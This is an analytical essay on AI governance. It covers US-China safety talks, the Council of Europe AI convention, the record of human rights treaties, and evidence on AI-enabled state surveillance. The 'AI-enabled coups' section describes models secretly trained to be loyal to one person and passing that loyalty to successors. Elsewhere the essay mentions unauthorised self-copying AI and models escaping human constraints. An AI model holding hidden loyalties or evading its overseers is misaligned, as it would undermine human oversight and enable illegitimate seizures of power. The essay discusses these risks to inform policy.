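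Threats could also backfire. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China, which controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, answered earlier American trade pressure by restricting exports of them. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues for keeping AI safety out of the trade contest altogether and writes that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". Separating the two would protect safety talks from a quarrel over tariffs, but it would also leave the United States with less to offer. Few observers expected a large bargain soon. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged in September that neither country was ready to slow down, though the two countries had plenty to discuss.

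### Chinese statements on AI risk

Chinese officials increasingly describe the danger in terms Amodei might use. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

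These statements make Wagman's approach more plausible, because a government that sees the danger has its own reason to want limits on AI. They do not prove that China would accept inspections. Xi's November call for human control of AI may also be a call for party control, since a government has political as well as safety reasons to fear a model it can't direct. Chinese companies' safety practices also lagged behind the rhetoric. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, according to Anthropic, which competes with them.

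China also wants to help write the rules. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that participants at the World AI Conference in July agreed to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

The main Chinese objection is that safety rules could be a way to keep China behind. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gave this warning before the September talks. An unofficial commentary, Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026), compared the American appeals for a slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that concealed a plot to kill the guest. It predicted that American standards for testing models and monitoring compute would become the international template, and that the West would blame China for refusing to sign.

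Amodei compared a limit on the speed of AI progress to the Soviet–American talks on strategic arms. That precedent may not appeal to Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when its columnist mentioned Cold War nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), adds that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Harsh words alone seldom stop governments from talking, but maintaining export controls gives the Chinese suspicion a factual basis.

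### Repression inside China

A deal limited to catastrophic risks would not restrain China's censors and police, but that alone is not a strong objection to it. The 1963 nuclear test ban did not address Soviet labour camps, and it still reduced radioactive fallout for everyone, including Soviet citizens. A treaty that covered surveillance would have to cover American surveillance as well, and probably neither government would sign it.

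The concessions offered to China matter more. Wagman's brakes would give the party nothing it could use against its own people. If the United States instead won China's agreement by easing chip controls, Chinese security agencies could use some of the extra compute, which would make repression easier. Negotiators could lower that risk by offering to restrain American AI development, or by limiting chip sales to data centres that outsiders can inspect.

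Amodei's plan requires members to refrain from repression, but that condition doesn't bind governments that stay outside. Withholding chips might slow some surveillance in China, though the party can run much of it without frontier models. The condition could matter more in countries that want American technology and don't depend on AI for control, such as fragile democracies or monarchies with cheap energy. But the coalition would have reasons to overlook abuses there, because it would want their data centres and would not want them to turn to China.

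## International law as a check on governments, and its record

Under Amodei's plan, a coalition member that spied on its own citizens would apparently decide for itself whether it had broken the rules. Many human rights lawyers argue for an outside judge in such cases, because a government that ignores its own limits, or changes them when they become inconvenient, needs a limit it can't change alone. On this view, governments' domestic misuse of AI strengthens the case for international rules, provided the rules apply to governments as well as companies.

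Europe's human rights system grew out of similar reasoning. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that newly established democracies were the keenest to give the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 a court with compulsory powers. Older democracies such as Britain resisted, as did dictatorships. Moravcsik concluded that the new democracies feared who might govern them next and wanted to limit what those governments could do.

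Patel has a similar fear about whoever ends up running an AI regulator, and a treaty that required licensing could make a bad regulator harder to remove. A treaty that limited police use of AI would be just as hard to undo, but that difficulty would protect citizens.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius that September. Eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

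The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) is aimed first at governments, whereas most proposed treaties on frontier models are aimed at companies. Each party must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by contractors acting for them. For other private companies, a party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). Norway and the EU chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

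Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide who should lose their benefits. The government must have rules for assessing the risks to people's rights, keeping records, monitoring the results and, where appropriate, testing the model before its first use. A person who loses benefits must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must have somewhere to complain. Governments must also try to prevent the use of AI to undermine courts, elections or the separation of powers.

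The convention does not ban any use of AI. It requires each party to consider whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that it should ban or suspend them, but leaves the decision to that party. The preamble opposes repressive uses such as arbitrary surveillance and censorship, though a preamble creates no duties. According to the explanatory report, the drafters wanted governments to apply their existing obligations to AI and did not intend to create any new human rights.

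Supervision is mostly domestic. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically afterward. The conference consists of government representatives, who can make recommendations and help settle disputes but can't impose penalties. Someone who loses a case at home can't take it to an international body under this convention. A government can leave by giving three to four months' notice.

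By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

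So far, the Council of Europe's convention on AI has reached the governments that need it least. The EU already had its own AI Act, which it will use to carry out most of its duties under the convention. Turkey, Serbia and Azerbaijan belong to the Council of Europe but have not signed. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration's hostility to global rules makes ratification unlikely. China, which did not take part in the negotiations, can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

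### The national-security exemption

A party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

The explanatory report narrows the exemption somewhat. The treaty still applies to ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. If a security agency and a housing office use the same system, the treaty applies to the housing office's use. But the exemption extends to private companies as well as state agencies, so a government keeps it when it hires a contractor.

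*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". Such an exemption means a government doesn't have to justify itself under the convention at all. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had objected to a clause of this kind during the negotiations, arguing that the convention should work like European human rights law (ECNL, 2023). That law lets a government restrict some rights for national security, but the government has to show that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate.

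One defence of the exemption is that the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to security services. ECNL replied that countries outside Europe would probably ratify the AI convention too, and the European Convention does not bind them. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed the AI convention, and the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints against any of them. They have other human rights obligations, but those are generally harder for an individual to enforce.

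The exemption also lets a government largely decide for itself what counts as national security. The convention applies when police scan a crowd for a wanted thief, but if a security service scans the same crowd for extremists, the government can say that national security is at stake, and the convention provides no international judge to review that claim. The EU's ratification does not solve this problem, because the AI Act also excludes systems used only for national security, according to a proposal published by EU Monitor. The drafters probably gained signatures by including the exemption, but they gave up much of the outside check on the agencies most likely to abuse AI.

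### Red lines and missing commitments

Other campaigners want outright prohibitions. In September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent politicians and scientists signed, including 10 Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere, with strong enforcement by an independent body. The organisers left the exact list to governments but suggested mass surveillance as one candidate. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement.

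The suggestions also include a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Negotiators could easily keep that ban and drop the one on mass surveillance, because many governments already use mass surveillance, while few would lose anything by banning self-copying AI. A ban on mass surveillance would also need a definition that officials could not read narrowly, which is the difficulty Patel saw in domestic law.

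In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse suggests a reason for the slow progress: he thinks AI regulation can protect human rights only if a regulator has the practical ability to make and enforce rules for the main developers and users, technological power within its own jurisdiction, and a commitment to rights that constrains both the state and the market. None of the three major jurisdictions has more than two of these.

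China has the reach and the technology. Its data protection law resembles Europe's on paper but protects citizens against companies far more than against the state. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies but has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety. The EU is the most committed to human rights, and its AI Act bans social scoring and most live face recognition in public places. However, the Act includes some worrying exceptions for police and migration authorities, and companies outside the EU build most of the frontier models.

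Risse stresses the weak regulation of companies in the United States. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can have few rules to protect citizens and still put great pressure on a company. That case lacked a legal limit on what the government could do with AI, and broader regulatory powers would not have supplied one.

Risse's argument does not show that an international agreement would combine the strengths of all three. A treaty that needed everyone's consent might protect human rights only as far as China and the United States would accept. Risse thinks a global moratorium on frontier development would be sensible, but calls it a wish without a theory of how to bring it about. He would begin with compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, modelled on aviation, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. He would also ban exports of AI for mass surveillance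 and fully autonomous decisions to kill.

The export ban would help people in countries that buy surveillance systems, but a government could still use such systems at home. Risse also writes that all three jurisdictions have ratified the human rights framework, which overstates China's commitment. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting privacy, speech and peaceful assembly, in 1998 but never ratified it.

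### *Glukhin v. Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first judgment by an international court on police use of face recognition. It shows how an outside check on a government works when a person can use it. On 23 August 2019, the applicant, a Moscow resident called Nikolay Glukhin, took the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests.

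An anti-extremism unit of the metro police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel. Within days it had identified Glukhin and found his address, and it collected recordings from cameras in the stations. Officers arrested him at a station a week after the protest. According to Glukhin, they told him that the face recognition cameras had identified him.

Russian law allowed a person to demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless the person used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros), the maximum for the offence. Glukhin appealed, arguing that the police had used search powers intended only for crimes. Russia's Constitutional Court had interpreted those powers in the same way in 1998. The appeal court answered that the police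 had collected the evidence lawfully under a different act, and that it didn't matter whether the protest was peaceful.

The European Court of Human Rights found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It held that using intrusive face recognition technology against a peaceful protester did not meet a "pressing social need" and could discourage others from protesting. The court also said that governments using face recognition need detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when cameras identify people live.

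The judges also faced a problem of proof, because the police had not recorded how they identified Glukhin. *European Court of Human Rights*, by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, describes how the court inferred from the circumstances that the police had used face recognition, which Russia did not deny. ARTICLE 19 intervened in the case and campaigns for a moratorium on the technology. The inference matters for future cases because people who suspect secret surveillance rarely have documents to prove it.

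The judgment could do little for people in Moscow. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention that September. The court could still rule on earlier events, but Russia had stopped answering its letters. A Russian law of June 2022 had also ended enforcement of judgments that became final after 15 March that year. Meanwhile, live face recognition had spread from more than 3,000 of Moscow's cameras in 2017 to all of its roughly 175,000 by September 2020, seven months after Glukhin applied to the court. By 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras.

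The judgment is more useful in the 46 states that remain. A protester in any of them can cite it before a national court, and a government that writes a law on face recognition knows what the judges in Strasbourg will look for. But the judgment does not prohibit the technology, and a government with detailed rules might still persuade the Strasbourg court that it needed face recognition to find a violent criminal.

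Before the expulsion, the court's judgments had led to some changes in Russia. The Council of Europe's *Execution of the European Court of Human Rights' Judgments* lists 63 Russian human rights problems that its Committee of Ministers considered resolved. For example, Russia set time limits on some pretrial detention, and prisons stopped withholding letters to the court. The list is the Council's own account of its achievements, and the Council warns that problems could return.

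A government could also fix most of the 63 problems without giving up political control. Thirty-eight of them concern detention or fair trials. Only two concern freedom of assembly and association, and both are about registering or dissolving political parties. None is about street protests or surveillance, although the court had ruled in 2015, in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, that Russian law did not adequately protect people against secret phone interception.

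### Do human rights treaties change behaviour?

Russia is only one example, and it was unusually hostile by the end. Scholars have compared many countries to see whether governments behave better after they ratify human rights treaties.

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than countries that had not. But after Hathaway allowed for other differences, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. Hathaway suggested that a government can ratify an unenforced treaty to look respectable, which relieves the pressure to change.

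A government might ratify a treaty because it is already under criticism for torture, for example, so a result like this does not prove that treaties do harm. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons tried to separate the effect of a treaty from the effect of the kind of government that ratifies it. She used factors that make ratification more likely, such as a country's legal tradition and whether its neighbours had ratified, and combined the statistics with case studies of countries such as Chile and Israel. She found that several treaties did improve behaviour, mainly in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so.

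Simmons explains this by what people in each country can do with a treaty. People in a stable democracy need it less, because domestic law already protects them fairly well. People under a secure dictatorship need it badly, but they have no independent court and may be jailed for organising. In the countries in between, people have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of success. Lawyers can cite it in court, campaigners can demand that the government keep its promise, and politicians may have to take a position on it.

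Daniel Hill's *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010) matched countries that had ratified treaties with similar ones that had not. Countries that had ratified the treaty on discrimination against women had better women's rights than their matches, but those that had ratified the torture convention had worse records of abuse.

Christopher Fariss found a likely reason for some of the bad results in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Researchers usually score countries using annual reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the decades, the reports' writers gathered more information and applied stricter standards. More countries were ratifying treaties over the same period, so their records could seem to get worse even when their behaviour had not. When Fariss corrected for the changing standard, countries that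 had ratified the torture convention turned out to have better records.

Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) is probably the study with the clearest lesson for AI. Lupu found that governments that joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights became more respectful of freedom of speech, religion, assembly and association. He found no such improvement in torture, killings and disappearances. Lupu attributes the difference to courts' need for evidence. A newspaper ban is itself evidence, whereas torturers work in secret and frighten witnesses.

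AI surveillance is often closer to torture in this respect. A person may never learn that a model read their messages or matched their face, so they have nothing to take to court. Glukhin found out because the police arrested him and, by his account, told him. Someone the police had only added to a list would have had no case.

The research therefore supports a limited version of the argument for outside rules. A treaty is most likely to help people whose country still has courts, journalists and opposition groups that can use it. Such countries include a democracy whose citizens worry about its future, much like the governments Moravcsik studied. A treaty would do much less for people in China. The AI convention's supervision is also weak, which, according to Hathaway, lets governments take credit for ratifying without changing much.

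### International mandates that served repression

These studies cover treaties written to restrain governments. Other international rules require governments to pursue dangerous people, and some governments have used those rules against their critics.

On 28 September 2001, just over two weeks after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373. It ordered every state to make terrorism a serious crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them refuge, but it did not define terrorism. States had to report their progress to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee. Its first chairman, Jeremy Greenstock, told the Security Council in January 2002 that monitoring human rights was outside the committee's mandate. A year later the Security Council told states that their measures had to comply with human rights law.

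Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012) counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws since the September 11 attacks. Many defined terrorism broadly enough to cover political dissent. Ethiopia passed such a law in 2009, and in 2012 a court used it to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison. UN Security Council Resolution 1373 gave governments a respectable reason to pass broad laws, and the committee monitoring it questioned those that were slow to act. Ethiopia had imprisoned journalists before the resolution, so the wish to silence them was not new.

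The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, cannot make binding law. But it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and banks may then treat those countries as risky. In October 2001 the task force described charities and other non-profits as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. It withdrew that general claim in 2016 and told governments to concentrate on groups at real risk.

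By then many governments had learned to justify restrictions on civil groups by pointing to the standards. In December 2020, a year after the task force had found serious gaps in Turkey's controls, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also gave the interior ministry more power to inspect associations and to suspend staff and board members who faced terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors had brought such charges against many peaceful critics. The task force's threat of listing had given the government an opportunity to restrict associations, although the task force did not ask Turkey to persecute critics and later urged it to take a more targeted approach.

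Interpol, through which national police forces help one another, has been barred from political cases by its constitution since 1956. Governments have got around the rule by accusing opponents of ordinary crimes. They can then ask for a red notice, a request for police worldwide to find a person and hold them for extradition. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain, and Interpol's policy did not allow a notice in such a case. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but al-Araibi stayed in a Thai prison until February 2019.

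Interpol had already begun to check notices more carefully before publishing them. Since 2017 its complaints commission has been able to order the deletion of a person's file. These changes probably prevent many abuses. But a person may not learn about a notice until they reach a border, and officials in another country may keep acting on information that Interpol has withdrawn.

The UN cybercrime convention is too new to have a comparable record. Russia led the effort to start negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. Each party must be able to collect electronic evidence of serious crimes and share it with other parties. The convention defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. In some countries, such crimes include insulting the ruler or having a same-sex relationship.

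Democracies won several safeguards in the negotiations, and Iran tried and failed to remove some of them. Under one clause, the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights. A government may also refuse a request for help if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Because refusal is optional, two governments that both wanted to silence a critic could help each other, and neither would have reason to complain.

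### Technical standards and China's new organisation

Governments can also use international bodies to make surveillance technology seem like a normal purchase. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping face recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The agency's standards are voluntary, but countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia that lack the staff to write their own often adopt them as policy. The companies that propose a standard can then sell equipment that already meets it.

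A common format for storing pictures of faces makes a surveillance system cheaper to build and easier to connect to others, though it does not oblige anyone to watch protesters. Human rights groups find it hard to object to such standards in time, because they are mostly written in long technical meetings that few of these groups can afford to attend.

China's plans for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization are more ambitious. Premier Li Qiang proposed the body at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and participants at the following year's conference agreed to establish it. China presents it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, which have had little say in the rules so far. An action plan that China released with the proposal lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles.

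Poorer countries have good reasons to be interested, because they need models, computing power and training, and the American government has mostly offered them export deals or nothing. Risse's proposed fund would meet some of the same needs. But China has long used the principle of sovereignty to reject foreign criticism of how it treats its own citizens. An organisation that applied the principle in the same way might help members agree on safety tests, but it would not question how one of them used face recognition. If it also supplied surveillance systems, it could make repression easier. Its effect will depend largely on its founding rules and on which countries pay for it.

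### What separates the two groups

The European Court of Human Rights and the Counter-Terrorism Committee both checked whether governments complied with international rules they had agreed to. The court judges whether a government has gone too far, whereas the committee asked whether governments had done enough. A cautious official who answers only to a body like the committee has an incentive to arrest more people and freeze more accounts.

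The person whom a government mistreats also has very different options under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What governments must mainly do | Where a mistreated person can complain internationally |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights | Respect people's rights | The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Respect people's rights when using AI | Nowhere under the convention |
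| Resolution 1373 | Punish terrorism and freeze funds | Nowhere under the resolution |
| Financial Action Task Force standards | Supervise money and the groups that handle it | No formal complaints body |
| Interpol notices | Help other countries' police | Interpol's commission, usually after the notice has gone out |
| UN cybercrime convention | Collect and share electronic evidence | Nowhere under the convention |

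The AI convention has good aims but no international body to hear complaints, so it depends heavily on national courts and oversight bodies. Interpol shows that an organisation built to help governments can become less dangerous when it adds a complaints body.

Courts can also force such changes from outside. Under a programme separate from Resolution 1373, the Security Council kept a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda and required every country to freeze their assets. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, could not see or challenge the evidence against him. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU had violated his rights by freezing his assets without a fair hearing. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the list.

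A government is more likely to accept an outside limit, such as a court ruling, if it would lose something valuable by rejecting it. Russia could ignore the European Court of Human Rights once it had given up on membership in the Council of Europe. When the EU's court ordered Poland in 2021 to stop using a disciplinary body that threatened the independence of judges, Poland at first refused. The court fined Poland one million euros a day, and the EU held back billions in recovery funds. Poland abolished the body in 2022, though the court found that other parts of Poland's law on judges still violated EU rules.

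Most treaties proposed for frontier models resemble Resolution 1373 more than the European Convention. They would order governments to find and stop dangerous AI projects, and inspectors would look for governments that had done too little. The terms would probably be vague in places, because nobody can yet define a dangerous model precisely. Such a treaty would not necessarily be a mistake, since terrorism was also a real danger and countries needed to cooperate against it. But it would not restrain governments simply because it was international.

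## How far AI strengthens state control

People who disagree about international rules often also disagree about how much AI adds to state control, meaning a government's use of surveillance, censorship and coercion to keep its population obedient. If AI adds little, negotiators can concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave repression to other treaties, but if it adds a great deal, they also have to consider how every signatory will use the technology. The evidence so far suggests a real but moderate effect. Most of that evidence comes from face recognition, which is older than today's language models.

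### Fewer helpers and fewer refusals

To control a population, governments have always needed many people to watch and listen, sort the reports, decide who is a threat, and make arrests. In East Germany, about one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the secret police, the Stasi. At the same rate, the United States would need about 3.4 million informants. The East German figure comes from Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity.

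Governments have to pay the people who carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Patel gives the example of the night in 1989 when the Berlin Wall fell because East German border guards would not shoot at the people trying to cross. Most refusals are quieter, such as when an official works slowly on a case that seems unjust or tells a journalist about it. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls such officials "democracy's quiet sentinels" and warns that autocrats could use AI to find and remove them.

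Competent subordinates are a danger to a dictator, because a general who wins wars can also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal people over able ones and governed worse as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier on how AI might solve this problem. A dictator could use AI to monitor subordinates, for example by flagging a sudden change in an official's spending, or to replace them.

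Replacing officials with AI agents would remove people who might notice that something was wrong. The Windows on Theory essay describes a hypothetical tax agency staffed by AI agents, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent might be honest and still carry out these audits, because it would see only one taxpayer's file and could not know why someone had chosen that person. A human auditor may recognise the names from the news.

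AI can already do much of the watching and sorting involved in surveillance. A government that replaced all its informants with AI would still need police officers willing to act on what the system found, because AI cannot yet do much of the work of arresting people.

### What it would cost to watch every camera

Patel estimated the cost of using AI to monitor surveillance cameras in the United States, which he says has 100 million of them. In his example, a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, the units of data by which companies charge for using a model, and a fairly good open model costs 10 cents per million tokens.

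1. One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, one camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year, which cost about $315 to process.
3. For 100 million cameras, the bill is about $31.5 billion a year.

Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. The cost would then fall to about $3.2 billion after one year and $315 million after two. By 2030, he writes, the system might cost less than remodelling the White House. A single city could afford such a system much sooner, since one for Moscow's roughly 220,000 cameras would cost about $69 million in the first year.

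The estimate covers only the cost of feeding pictures to the model. It leaves out the model's answers, storing the pictures and connecting the cameras, many of which belong to shops and householders. It also leaves out the database of faces that a government would need to identify the people in the pictures. One frame every ten seconds is also infrequent, since a person walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in that time.

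Some of these omissions matter less than they seem to. Examining a frame every second would multiply the bill by ten, but if Patel is right about prices, that would delay the system by only a year. Patel's assumption about prices therefore matters more than any of the other numbers. The costs of connecting cameras and paying staff, however, will not fall nearly as fast.

Checking false alarms could be the largest cost. The system would examine 864 billion frames a day. If it raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would produce 864,000 false alarms daily. If each took ten minutes to check, the work would occupy 18,000 people for eight hours every day. A better model could check most of the alarms first, but officers would still have to follow up the rest.

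### AI-enabled coups and democracies

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning to democracies. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots and drones replaced enough soldiers, one person might be able to seize power without persuading anyone. That person would not need the whole military, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

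The report describes three ways someone might get this kind of control. A head of state could insist that military AI follow presidential orders, without settling what it should do when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to him, and those models could build the same loyalty into their successors, including one that the military later buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons or hack into the army's systems.

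A leader could also use AI to weaken democracy more gradually. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let them use these powers against chosen opponents. American law gives the government broad powers of this kind. Patel notes that it can buy much of the data people share with companies and read it without a warrant. He overstates this when he writes that such data has no constitutional protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of someone's past movements.

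In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which an American government uses legally purchased data against protesters. Federal agencies use the data to match anonymous social media accounts to real names, while the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that gain the protesters' trust and join their chat groups. The scenario doesn't require robots or new laws. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) argues that police use of AI may already be pushing democracies towards authoritarianism.

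Forethought's military scenarios depend on much stronger assumptions than its account of gradual decline, for which AI that can review tax files would be enough. The military scenarios all require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. Most also require an army that already relies heavily on autonomous weapons, although a small group with exclusive access to AI this capable might secretly build its own robot force. No coup of this kind has happened, so the report can only argue that one is plausible.

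AI also doesn't have to obey every order. Forethought expects the public to press for military and government systems that follow the law, and Patel wants AI to have a robust moral sense so that it can refuse as the border guards did. Under either approach, far fewer people would decide when to refuse. In 1989 each guard could decide, but with AI the decision would rest mostly with whoever trained the model.

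### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of what happened when Chinese police bought face recognition. *AI-tocracy* combines records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of local protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a face recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people.

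Police in China bought more face recognition systems after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the police might have been planning to buy the systems anyway, the researchers also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home while others protest elsewhere, but it doesn't affect police budgets. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

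It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, because police buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused protests. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually favoured unrest, and found that it had less effect where police already owned more of the technology. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without face recognition made no clear difference.

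Because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, places with more face recognition might have differed in some other way that discouraged protest. Beraja and colleagues tested several possibilities and found that neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought had no significant effect. The finding is still less certain than the one about purchases. In two of the four main versions of the analysis, it was statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

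The study also supports part of the argument about helpers. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The departments had saved some labour, but they still needed people to interpret the systems' output.

The contracts helped the companies too. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore helped pay for better AI, some of which the police could buy later. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

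Protest has continued since the study's data end. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as surveillance has grown. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution. This is consistent with the earlier result. For example, if growing hardship would raise the number of protests by half, but surveillance prevents a quarter of them, a place that used to have 100 protests would now have about 113, compared with 150 without surveillance.

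### False alarms and reluctant police

A government that uses AI to predict who will cause trouble has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the "calibration dilemma". If the government sets the threshold low, it punishes many harmless people and turns them against it, but if it sets it high, it misses real opponents.

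The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a city of 10 million would organise a protest.

| Setting | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 90% of organisers and flags 1% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 |
| High threshold: catches 50% of organisers and flags 0.01% of everyone else | 500 | 500 | About 1,000 |

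At the low threshold, fewer than one in 100 people flagged are organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more data and better engineering will not remove this dilemma, because people change their behaviour to avoid detection and local officials manipulate the figures by which Beijing judges them. Some errors will remain, but a much better model could catch 90% of the organisers and flag only 1,000 harmless people, which would make the government's choice far easier.

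Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. They call such swings "threshold whiplash". The episode shows that Chinese leaders sometimes retreat when controls affect too many people. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of AI, because the lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods regardless of whom a computer had flagged, and the economy was also suffering.

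The dilemma also applies only to governments that mind punishing harmless people. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities have combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the entire Uyghur population. A government that regards a whole ethnic group as suspect may not care how many of the people it flags are innocent, as long as it has enough police to control them.

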